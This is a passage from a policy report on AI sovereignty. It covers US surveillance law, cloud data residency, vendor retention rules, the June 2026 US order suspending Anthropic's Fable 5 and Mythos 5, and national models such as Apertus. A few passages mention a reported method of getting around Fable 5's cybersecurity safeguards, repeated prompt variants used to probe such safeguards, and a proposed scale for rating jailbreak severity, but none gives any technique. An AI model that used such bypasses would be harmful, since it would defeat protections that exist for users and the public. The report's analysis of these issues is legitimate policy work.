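Congress may restore the section before then. Senior Democrats as well as Republicans want to renew it before the new Congress sits, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). On 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include the renewal. Civil liberties groups want Congress to require a warrant before agencies search the collected data for Americans' communications. That reform would not protect a foreign public body or the people who call it.

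### Transfers from Europe to the United States

European companies and public bodies can send personal data to US companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, because the European Commission has decided that these companies protect the data adequately. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because of US surveillance.

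In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected the first court challenge to the current framework, brought by Philippe Latombe, the French politician who later chaired the parliamentary inquiry. The court held that bulk collection of data doesn't need prior authorisation if judges can review it afterwards, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October. The framework was in force and the appeal undecided when the law firm WilmerHale published *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) that December.

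Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data* reports that the General Court also said the Commission can suspend or repeal its decision if US law changes. The lapse of section 702 is such a change, though it appears to reduce surveillance. In June 2026 the chairs of two Senate committees urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If that order had weaker safeguards than the old law, it would give the framework's opponents a new argument.

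Britain's version of the framework doesn't cover law enforcement, according to the Police Digital Service's *Using Cloud Services for Law Enforcement Data Guideline* (2026). To use a US cloud, a British police force must therefore show that the transfer is necessary, rely on a contract with suitable safeguards, and assess matters such as the rule of law and legal redress in the receiving country. The guideline acknowledges that, oddly, two bodies can face different requirements for sending equally sensitive data to the same platform, because only one of them is doing police work.

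### One emergency call, step by step

Suppose a British ambulance service uses a US language model on a US company's cloud, and the company promises to store data only in Britain. A caller reports that her husband has collapsed and gives the address.

| Step | Can the cloud company read the text? | Do keys held by the ambulance service help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The service transcribes the call on its own computer. | No | Not needed |
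| 2. Its program sends the transcript over an encrypted connection. | Not on the way | No, the endpoint has to decrypt the connection. |
| 3. The model processes the transcript. | Yes, in the computer's memory | No |
| 4. Safety classifiers check the transcript and the reply. | Yes | No |
| 5. The company saves both, if its retention rules require it. | Yes, while it can use the key | Yes, if the service can withdraw the key |
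| 6. The reply returns over the encrypted connection. | Not on the way | No |

The storage promise applies only to step 5, and a setting can weaken it even there. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock can let the system send requests to other regions. If the model requires retention, Amazon then stores the text in the region that processed the request, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The ambulance service would have to turn this setting off or limit it to British regions.

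Encryption with customer-held keys protects saved files, but a model can't work on an encrypted transcript because encryption makes the text look random. The cloud company's software has to decrypt the transcript first, so the readable text is in the memory of the company's computer while the model runs. The ambulance service could refuse to release the key, but then it would get no answer from the model. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for a large language model during an emergency call.

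Confidential computing addresses step 3. It uses the sealed processor environment described earlier for attestation, and keeps the text encrypted in memory outside that environment. The ambulance service's key system releases the key only if the signed report on the software matches an approved version. The cloud company's staff then can't read the transcript while the model processes it. If the safety classifiers run inside the same environment, confidential computing also covers step 4.

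This protection could also have legal force. Arnaud David, Amazon's head of public policy for its cloud business in France and the EU, testified that the law requires a company to hand over only data it can technically access. But the vendor usually writes the software inside the sealed environment, and an update could copy text out, so the customer has to inspect each new version before approving it or trust someone else to do so. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft and Amazon also promise to fight orders in court and to compensate customers for unlawful disclosures. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues read these promises as an admission that technical controls don't remove US jurisdiction.

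A simpler precaution is to send less identifying data. The Police Digital Service recommends replacing identifying details before data reaches the cloud. A program on the ambulance service's own computer could replace each address with a code and keep the list that matches codes to addresses. A model can assess the urgency of a collapse without the house number. The program would miss some identifying details, and an unusual accident can identify a person even without a name.

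### Retention rules and the order to OpenAI

How long a vendor keeps text determines how much an order can reach. The average number of stored transcripts is

*N* = *r* × *d*

where *r* is the number of calls per day and *d* is the number of days the vendor keeps each one. A service with a million calls a year has about 2,740 a day. With 30-day retention, the vendor holds about 82,000 transcripts at any time. If it deletes each transcript after ten seconds of processing, it holds on average less than one.

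Anthropic introduced a 30-day minimum retention period with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and also applies it to Fable 5.1 and 5.2. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt. Staff can't read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can if an automated system flags it. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

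The rule also applies on other companies' clouds. Amazon keeps the text on its own systems and doesn't share it with Anthropic, but the customer must allow Amazon's staff to review it. A month before Fable 5 came out, Amazon told the French inquiry that its technology prevents it from accessing customers' data. That claim needs qualifying for these models, because Amazon has to be able to read at least some of the text.

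Anthropic softened the rule after customers complained, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Eligible customers can now temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The company is also introducing a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic can withdraw the zero-retention arrangement, and in *Your data* OpenAI reserves a similar right over its own zero-retention offer. An agency that relies on zero retention should check whether it still applies each time the agency changes models.

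A court can also override a vendor's deletion schedule. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output data it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, not a criminal or intelligence case. It covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations and much of the traffic from developers, but not customers with zero-retention agreements. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September.

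In the ambulance example, a preservation order of that length would have raised the number of stored transcripts from 82,000 to about 455,000. The order required data to be kept, but it didn't give the newspaper free access to every conversation. Even so, customers who had nothing to do with the lawsuit lost the deletion they had been promised. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because none of their data was stored.

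### Microsoft's testimony in France

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Senators asked him to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's explicit authorisation. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reported that he could not. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*, he said that Microsoft would have to comply with a valid US order, but that no European company or public body had been affected since Microsoft's transparency reports began in 2013.

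The parliamentary inquiry returned to the question in May 2026, when its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asked whether the companies were legally required to hand over data once a judge had upheld a demand. De Bilbao and David described court challenges and technical barriers but didn't answer yes or no. Geraud de Lescazes said that Google complies when a judge asks it to cooperate, whether the judge is American, French or Chilean. Chatelain took the other companies' lack of a direct answer as a yes, which is consistent with Carniaux's testimony.

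De Bilbao testified that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration, but mentioned one case involving a private company in the previous three years. If that company was European, the disclosure either came after Carniaux's testimony or contradicts it, and the published record doesn't show which.

### The bans on DeepSeek's service

Government bans on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, help distinguish concerns about a model from concerns about who hosts it. DeepSeek offers a hosted service and publishes the weights of its models. According to its privacy policy, it stores users' data in China. In February 2025, Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services from government devices. In July, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products and endpoints from public administration, but exempted open-weight models that agencies run locally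 without connecting to the company's servers.

The Czech exemption for local use suggests that the main concern was the company's access to data and the Chinese state's power over the company. If the government had objected mainly to the model's answers, it would have had almost as much reason to restrict local use. The exemption doesn't prove that the model is safe, so its safety has to be tested separately.

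The bans on DeepSeek don't fully separate location from jurisdiction, because its service involves both Chinese servers and a Chinese company. But the Czech ban covered DeepSeek's services wherever the servers were, so a DeepSeek data centre in Prague might not have satisfied it. If a US cloud company hosted the same model, text sent to it would come under US jurisdiction instead. A witness in another *Compte rendu* of the Assemblée nationale compared section 702 with China's 2017 intelligence law, since both allow secret access to data. The two countries' courts and safeguards differ greatly, but a state that deploys the model has no vote on either law.

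### What in-country storage is worth

A US court can compel a US company to produce data stored in London as well as in Virginia, and under section 702 the customer normally never finds out, so it can't object. Relying on data residency may therefore give the agency false confidence. The Police Digital Service advises forces to assume that a provider may face such an order, and to make sure that the provider can't supply readable data.

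Defenders of the large cloud companies say such orders are rare. Microsoft reports no disclosures of European public bodies' data, and Amazon reports none for any company or government outside the United States. Police Scotland rated the risk from the CLOUD Act as low in probability but high in impact, according to correspondence published by the ICO. The ICO concluded that police need not stop using cloud services because of the law. These are reasonable grounds for not treating disclosure as a routine risk. But the companies' figures are weaker evidence on section 702, because secrecy rules limit what they can publish. Latombe made this point at the hearing and asked why Congress was still debating the surveillance law if it produced nothing.

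The EU claims a similar power. Under a 2023 regulation, authorities in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever it is stored. Google alone receives about 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers roughly 80% of them. A domestic vendor could therefore still be compelled to disclose data, but mainly by authorities that answer to the deploying state's own courts and parliament.

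In-country storage and processing also have benefits that don't depend on jurisdiction. They can make it easier to comply with transfer rules. British police guidance calls for physical audits of sites that hold police data and suitable vetting of staff, both of which are easier within the country. Processing nearby is also slightly faster. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between Singapore and California, roughly 13,600 kilometres each way, takes at least 0.14 seconds. A chatbot that makes five calls in a row would lose about 0.7 seconds. Users might notice that delay, but it is small compared with the time the models take to answer.

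How much the remaining risk matters depends on who would want the data. US agencies have little reason to seek a transcript about a collapsed man in Leeds, and an ambulance service could reasonably accept the risk if it removes the address and uses zero retention. A national cyber defence team, however, may send a foreign model details of unrepaired flaws in its own government's systems. The vendor's home intelligence agencies would have an obvious interest in those details, and storing the data in the team's own country would do little to keep it out of their reach.

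## Access cut off by the vendor's home government

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company disabled both for all customers. Customers had no time to prepare, and general access did not return for 19 days. An order for data, by contrast, would have left the service running. Political scientists had described this kind of government power seven years earlier.

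### Weaponized interdependence

Newcomers to the networks that carry payments or data around the world tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that a state with legal power over a hub can use it against others by watching what passes through (the panopticon effect) or by shutting an opponent out (the chokepoint effect). A state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can order the hub to do these things.

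SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is one of the main examples in writing on weaponized interdependence. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under US and European pressure. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. By that definition, a state that cuts off access to a hub is using it as a weapon only if doing so helps the state bargain.

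Large AI vendors resemble hubs in both respects. The CLOUD Act and section 702 let US authorities see what customers send, and the June order closed the endpoint. But a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas an ambulance service gains little when other ambulance services use the same model. It can change vendors without losing contact with anyone, although this hardly helps in the first hours after a cut-off. Customers stay with a vendor because its model is good and replacing it takes work, so the home state's power should weaken if good substitutes appear.

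### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cybersecurity project.

The order arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That was 10:21 on Friday night in London and 5:21 on Saturday morning in Singapore. The letter cited national security powers and barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from both models. It gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)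 reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the order did not require, because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government used an export control, a rule that limits the transfer of sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. Lawyers call such a transfer a deemed export when it takes place inside the country. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that compliance could cover programs as well as people who log in. If a company's software forwards a foreign employee's request to a controlled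 model, the company may be exporting the technology.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI and security. |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic disables them for everyone. |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations. |
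| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide. |
| 9 July | The Commerce Department clears GPT-5.6 for public release. |

Researchers at Amazon had prompted the government's action by reporting a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed nothing dangerous that was unique to Fable 5. In the company's tests, several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

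The directive's connection to the executive order of 2 June is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, an entry in a regulatory database, notes that the directive followed the order. Anthropic mentions one of the order's provisions, a clearing house through which government agencies share information on software vulnerabilities. But Anthropic describes the directive as an export control, and the timing doesn't prove that the executive order was its legal basis.

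### The terms of Fable 5's return

Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. It blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. A security team that had tested Fable 5 before 12 June would therefore have to retest it. Customers knew about the change, unlike GPT-4o users in April 2025.

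Not everyone regained access on 1 July. Anthropic restored its own platforms first and promised to restore Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible", so a public body that bought the model through a cloud company may have waited longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to return Mythos 5 to Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad. BT had joined Glasswing that month, but it is unclear whether it was already using Mythos 5 or when it could use it again.

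Anthropic also committed to giving US officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its technical staff helping to test them. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research. The company presents these commitments partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, so the suspension didn't prompt all of them. But they came in the same announcement as the end of the controls, and the company had good reason to offer more than it otherwise would have.

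### The staged release of GPT-5.6

From 26 June, only about 20 organisations could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, all with the Trump administration's approval. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* describes them as US companies and organisations. The restriction ended on 9 July, when the Commerce Department cleared the models for the public, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026), a newsletter on British dependence on foreign technology.

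A staged release can put foreign defenders at a disadvantage, though it cannot break a service that already works, because no outside service can yet depend on the new model. If GPT-5.6 found flaws that older models missed, the approved American organisations had 13 days to search their own software before a British hospital or police force could start. The delay may also have kept attackers away from the model, so its overall effect on the hospital's security is hard to judge.

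### Reactions in Britain

The British government, then led by Keir Starmer, spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. It was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain got no exemption, even though its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had examined both models before their release.

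On 16 June the House of Lords debated the episode. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister arguing that sovereignty meant having "leverage over key parts of the value chain", such as new types of chips, and not just controlling AI models. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Britain would acquire its own chokepoint. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, thought access to American models would be restricted again. Another member saw no hidden agenda, since the US government had acted on a security flaw and American companies had also lost access to the models.

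The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned about reliance on US-controlled models in *Science diplomacy* (2026), its report of 7 July. The committee concluded that the restrictions exposed "shortcomings" in a policy that relies partly on alliances, according to *Tech sovereignty*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. It asked the government to define technology sovereignty and state how it would balance domestic capability against dependence on trusted partners. Ministers had refused on national security grounds to list the capabilities they wanted Britain to control. The committee replied that secrecy was unlikely to hide much from Russia or China and left British companies "in the dark".

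The report also warned that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies for access, as the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) noted. The emphasis had changed since *Rewiring the state* (2026), five weeks earlier, in which the same committee described dependence on overseas technology as a weakness that adversaries could exploit.

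Two days after publication, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the order proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). Onwurah also said the government's framework for deciding which technologies to own, develop with partners or simply access was too high-level to guide real decisions. For a public safety service, choosing to "access" a foreign model means assuming that the supply will continue. A service that can tolerate only seconds of interruption needs to know what happens when it doesn't.

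The committee's conclusion about the US government's power is sound, but its report is weak evidence of how much damage that power could do. The inquiry began in April 2025 and concentrated on health, quantum technology and space. The AI restrictions came near the end of the inquiry, and the committee used them as an example. It did not survey public services to find out which would stop without an American model.

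### The argument for a threat to public safety

The June order can support an argument with three premises:

1. The vendor's home state can order a cut-off that takes effect immediately.
2. A public safety service uses a model that the order covers.
3. The service has no substitute ready within the time it can tolerate, so *S* > *T*.
4. Therefore the home state can harm the service, or extract concessions from the government that runs it.

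The premises are enough to support the claim about harm. For the home state to extract concessions, the deploying state must also believe the threat, and the home state must want something the deploying state can give.

There is little doubt that the United States can cut off access quickly. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. Whatever the exact time, the company announced the suspension on the day it received the letter, even though it disagreed with the decision. Its contracts with foreign customers could not have protected them. The case doesn't show that every home government could or would do the same, such as Denmark ordering Corti to stop serving Seattle.

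### Whether any safety service was affected

No public safety service, such as an emergency line, police system or government safety filter, is known to have lost a function because of the June suspension. No such case appears in Anthropic's statements, the Lords debate or Onwurah's account to the Commons. Some security teams, particularly within Project Glasswing, may have lost a useful tool without saying so publicly.

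This is unsurprising, because the models were only three days old and a careful public body would still have been testing them. The order did not cover the Claude model named in GOV.UK Chat's record or the OpenAI model behind LionGuard 2. This supports the objection that the government restricted only the newest models, while safety services normally run on older ones.

That objection becomes less reassuring over time. Customers eventually have to move to newer models as older ones are retired, and before long all of Anthropic's larger models may be at least as capable as Fable 5 was in June. An order based on a fixed level of capability would then cover many ordinary services, although officials might raise the threshold as the technology spreads.

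A service can also switch to a new model without anyone choosing to. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their model names, aliases and routing rules for references to the suspended models. An alias is a general name that the vendor redirects to its latest version. A police transcription tool that used an alias could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working on 12 June, before anyone had finished testing the new model.

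Cyber defence is the public safety use most exposed to an order of this kind, because defenders want the strongest model as soon as it exists. It is also fairly tolerant of interruptions. A team that can't scan its code for 19 days finds flaws later, but the networks it protects keep running. The harm depends on whether attackers find those flaws first, perhaps with a model from another country.

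### Whether a substitute would have been ready

In June the obvious substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, which the same company offered through the same software. A service that had moved to Fable 5 that week could go back to the model it had used the week before, with its old tests and thresholds. If the engineers had kept the old configuration, *S* might be only minutes.

A service that had designed its work around Fable 5 would have been worse off. The quick migration in the earlier example takes 42 days, so a team that began on 12 June would have finished on 24 July, more than three weeks after the model came back. In the meantime, it could have used an untested substitute or worked without a model. A triage system that handles a million calls a year would have taken about 52,000 calls during the 19 days the model was unavailable. In a system like Seattle's, dispatchers would have handled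 those calls without the prompts.

A second vendor helps only if the same order doesn't cover both. Suppose two American models are each unavailable 0.5% of the time because of their own faults, and the faults are independent. Both would be down together for

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes a year

If a government order removed both for 19 days once every ten years, it would add an average of 19 × 24 / 10 ≈ 46 hours a year, about 200 times as much. The frequency is a guess, but the conclusion holds even if such orders are far rarer. In late June, Fable 5 was unavailable while GPT-5.6 was open only to approved organisations. Older models from both companies still worked, so a service with two American vendors would probably have coped, but a broader order could have left it with no working model.

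### Security measure or bargaining tool

The evidence suggests that the US government acted for security reasons, not to pressure allies. It responded to a report about the model's safeguards and lifted the controls after Anthropic added a new classifier. No account of the episode describes the US demanding anything from Britain or another foreign government in exchange for access.

The government's motive makes no immediate difference to a service that has lost its model, but it helps predict whether access will be cut off again. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the government acted on a fairly small risk, and similar reports could trigger more orders. Anthropic also accepts that no vendor can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A government could therefore interrupt foreign services repeatedly even if it never intended to use AI as leverage.

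To reduce this uncertainty, Anthropic is drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores each jailbreak on how much new capability it gives the attacker, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If officials used the scale, customers would have some idea of what might lead to a suspension. But the proposal would not oblige the US government to follow it or to give foreign customers notice.

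American users lost access too, because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. That offers only limited reassurance. If vendors learn to verify nationality, as Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies implies they may have to, the next order could leave American users connected, removing one of the main domestic reasons to end a suspension quickly. The government had already moved in this direction by 26 June, when it let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again before partners abroad.

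A dispute in the autumn also makes it harder to separate the security motive from national preference. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted another reason, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

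The request concerned unreleased models, so it did not cut off any system already in use. But the institute's early tests serve public safety. After testing Mythos, it worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on their defences, and later access would delay such warnings. In October the US government withdrew the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Britain regained its access within weeks, but only because the US government reversed its decision. On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told the Commons that the institute "continues to test" the most capable models before deployment, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

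The clearest concessions came from Anthropic, which gave its own government earlier access and more information. Whether a home state could get similar concessions from another government depends on the cost of refusing. Let *q* be the probability that the home state carries out its threat, *H* the harm from a cut-off, and *K* the cost of giving in. A government that compares only these costs gives in if

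*q* × *H* > *K*

Suppose *q* is 0.2, *H* is £50 million and *K* is £5 million. The expected harm is £10 million, which is more than *K*, so the government gives in. If a fallback reduces the harm to £20 million, the expected harm is £4 million, which is less than *K*. The government then refuses, so the fallback is useful even if nobody switches it on. Real governments would also consider their reputation, because giving in once may invite further demands.

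### The cost of repeated cut-offs

A government that cuts off foreign access too often gives other countries a reason to build alternatives. The US government has a large commercial interest in keeping foreign customers. Anthropic complained that the order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If foreign governments came to expect such recalls, they would buy fewer American models, and the United States would lose both revenue and some of its power to monitor or cut off access.

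The fear of losing customers should make deliberate coercion rarer, but it doesn't protect a service during an emergency. The officials who issue an order don't bear its commercial cost, and customers take months or years to leave. In June the government suspended access for more than two weeks, despite the commercial loss, over a flaw the company considered minor. A more serious security threat would justify a longer suspension, and the fear of losing customers would restrain the government less.

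Leaving a vendor is also difficult. In *Locked in* (November 2026), the British think tank IPPR considers it a realistic possibility that critical systems will lose access. It doubts that Britain could control a chokepoint on its own and recommends managing the dependence with other middle powers. If that is right, customers' threats to leave will remain weak until several countries have a credible alternative.

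### Sanctions and company bans

Governments and companies can also restrict particular customers while a product stays on sale to everyone else. In a Commons debate in March 2026 (Hansard, 2026), the MP Martin Wrigley suggested defining sovereign technology as something a foreign power could not switch off. His example was the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had supposedly been cut off from its Microsoft systems.

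In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts describe one official losing Microsoft's services, not the whole court, and they leave open whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision.

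Anthropic has restricted access to its models without being ordered to by its government. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it doesn't sell its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that such companies might have to share data with their governments or help their intelligence services, and that they could use its models to develop rival systems. Several governments banned DeepSeek's service out of the same concern about foreign governments' legal power over companies.

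| Case | Who decided | What the restriction depended on | Would another model from the same vendor help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | The model and the user's nationality | Yes, older models stayed available. |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | OpenAI, with US government approval of the first users | The model and a list of approved organisations | Yes |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | The US government imposed the sanctions; accounts of the disconnection differ. | A named person | Probably not |
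| Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Anthropic | Who owns the customer | No |

An agency can prepare for an order against one model by keeping an older model ready. Sanctions against the agency itself would probably bar every American vendor from serving it, so its fallback would have to run without any of them. Such sanctions are a remote risk for most allied governments, but an international court or a police unit that investigates American officials has more reason to plan for them.

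An AI company's ban can affect a public body through its contractors. Suppose a city buys emergency call software from a local firm that uses Claude, and a Chinese group then acquires 60% of the firm. Under Anthropic's ownership rule, the firm would lose its right to use the model, even though neither the city nor the United States had changed its policy. The city could require its contractor to report any planned change of ownership early enough to test a replacement.

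## National and regional models

A sovereign model is one that a state, or a body under its law, can run, inspect, change and keep running without a foreign party's consent. An order like the one that suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 could not shut down such a model. Several governments are paying for sovereign models, but have chosen quite different ways to get them.

### Sovereignty by layers

A public body can run a model if it has the weights and enough computers. To inspect the model, it also needs the developers' records of the training data, because the weights reveal little about that data. To change the model, it needs staff who can train it further. To keep a service going for ten years, it needs spare parts and, at some point, a better model.

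A model can therefore be sovereign at one layer and depend on a foreign supplier at another. For each layer, the table gives a rough estimate of how long a service would keep working if a foreign supplier stopped cooperating.

| Layer | What the supplier could refuse | How long the service would last |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Access to the model | Seconds |
| Data centre | Use of the computers | Hours to weeks |
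| Chips the government owns | Replacements and repairs | Several years |
| Weights the government holds | Newer versions | Indefinitely, but the model becomes outdated |
| Staff | Maintenance | Until the next serious fault |

If *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the times for the layers that depend on foreigners, the service lasts

*L* = min(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ)

A country that trains its own model but runs it on a foreign company's cloud could still lose the service within hours if the company cut off access. The same model could run for years in a government data centre on American chips that the government had already bought. Dependence on foreign chips is therefore a greater risk to developing the next model than to handling emergency calls now.

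Many people use "sovereign AI" more loosely, some to mean only that sensitive data stays in the country. Nolan notes that this vagueness lets governments claim progress without attempting the harder parts. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), few of the products that local companies sell under this label are fully domestic, and most rely on American technology or foreign models.

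### Training from scratch in Switzerland and the EU

Apertus, the Swiss model, probably comes closest to the full definition. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training data and code. The core team listed in the technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), works at the two universities, and a Swiss law firm advised it. The team trained the model on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. Alps runs on Nvidia chips, so Apertus still depends on an American company for hardware.

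The current version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. It can process images and audio as well as text. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in CSCS's announcement (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

The original 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss AI model, is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning on its developers' own benchmarks, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Openness accounts for part of the gap, because the developers used only public data that they could document and that complied with copyright,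 while commercial developers often train on licensed or undisclosed material.

Documented data lets outsiders look for the causes of a fault, but doesn't prevent it. Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems, as Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*.

The canton of Ticino is introducing Apertus to translate administrative documents, many of them confidential. The company Artificialy trained the smaller version of Apertus further on translations, and the canton runs it on graphics processors in its own data centre. In Artificialy's tests, this training raised the model's score from 90% to 94%, compared with 92% for the larger Apertus and 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Artificialy has an interest in good scores, and a first group of about 100 employees had not yet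 tried the tool when EPFL published the results. The canton's staff can also use DeepL, an online translation service, but they sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first, which they don't need to do with the in-house tool.

The EU has spread a similar effort over many institutions. OpenEuroLLM has 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. According to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Charles University in Prague coordinates the project and AMD Silo AI, part of an American chip company, co-leads it. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that the project had also received more than 10 million hours of processor time on four public supercomputers.

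OpenEuroLLM's first official model appeared in December 2026. *Prelude 9B* describes a model with nine billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which the consortium trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the data, which leaves roughly 2 trillion tokens for all the other languages. On multilingual benchmarks, Prelude was consistently among the strongest open models the consortium tested. But it only continues text, because the consortium has not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The consortium warns against using it for high-stakes decisions. A version with further training should follow within weeks.

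### State support for companies in South Korea and elsewhere

South Korea has the most ambitious programme. It began in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The government supplies the teams with chips and eliminates some teams at each stage. The internet company Naver was among the first eliminated, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (January 2026).

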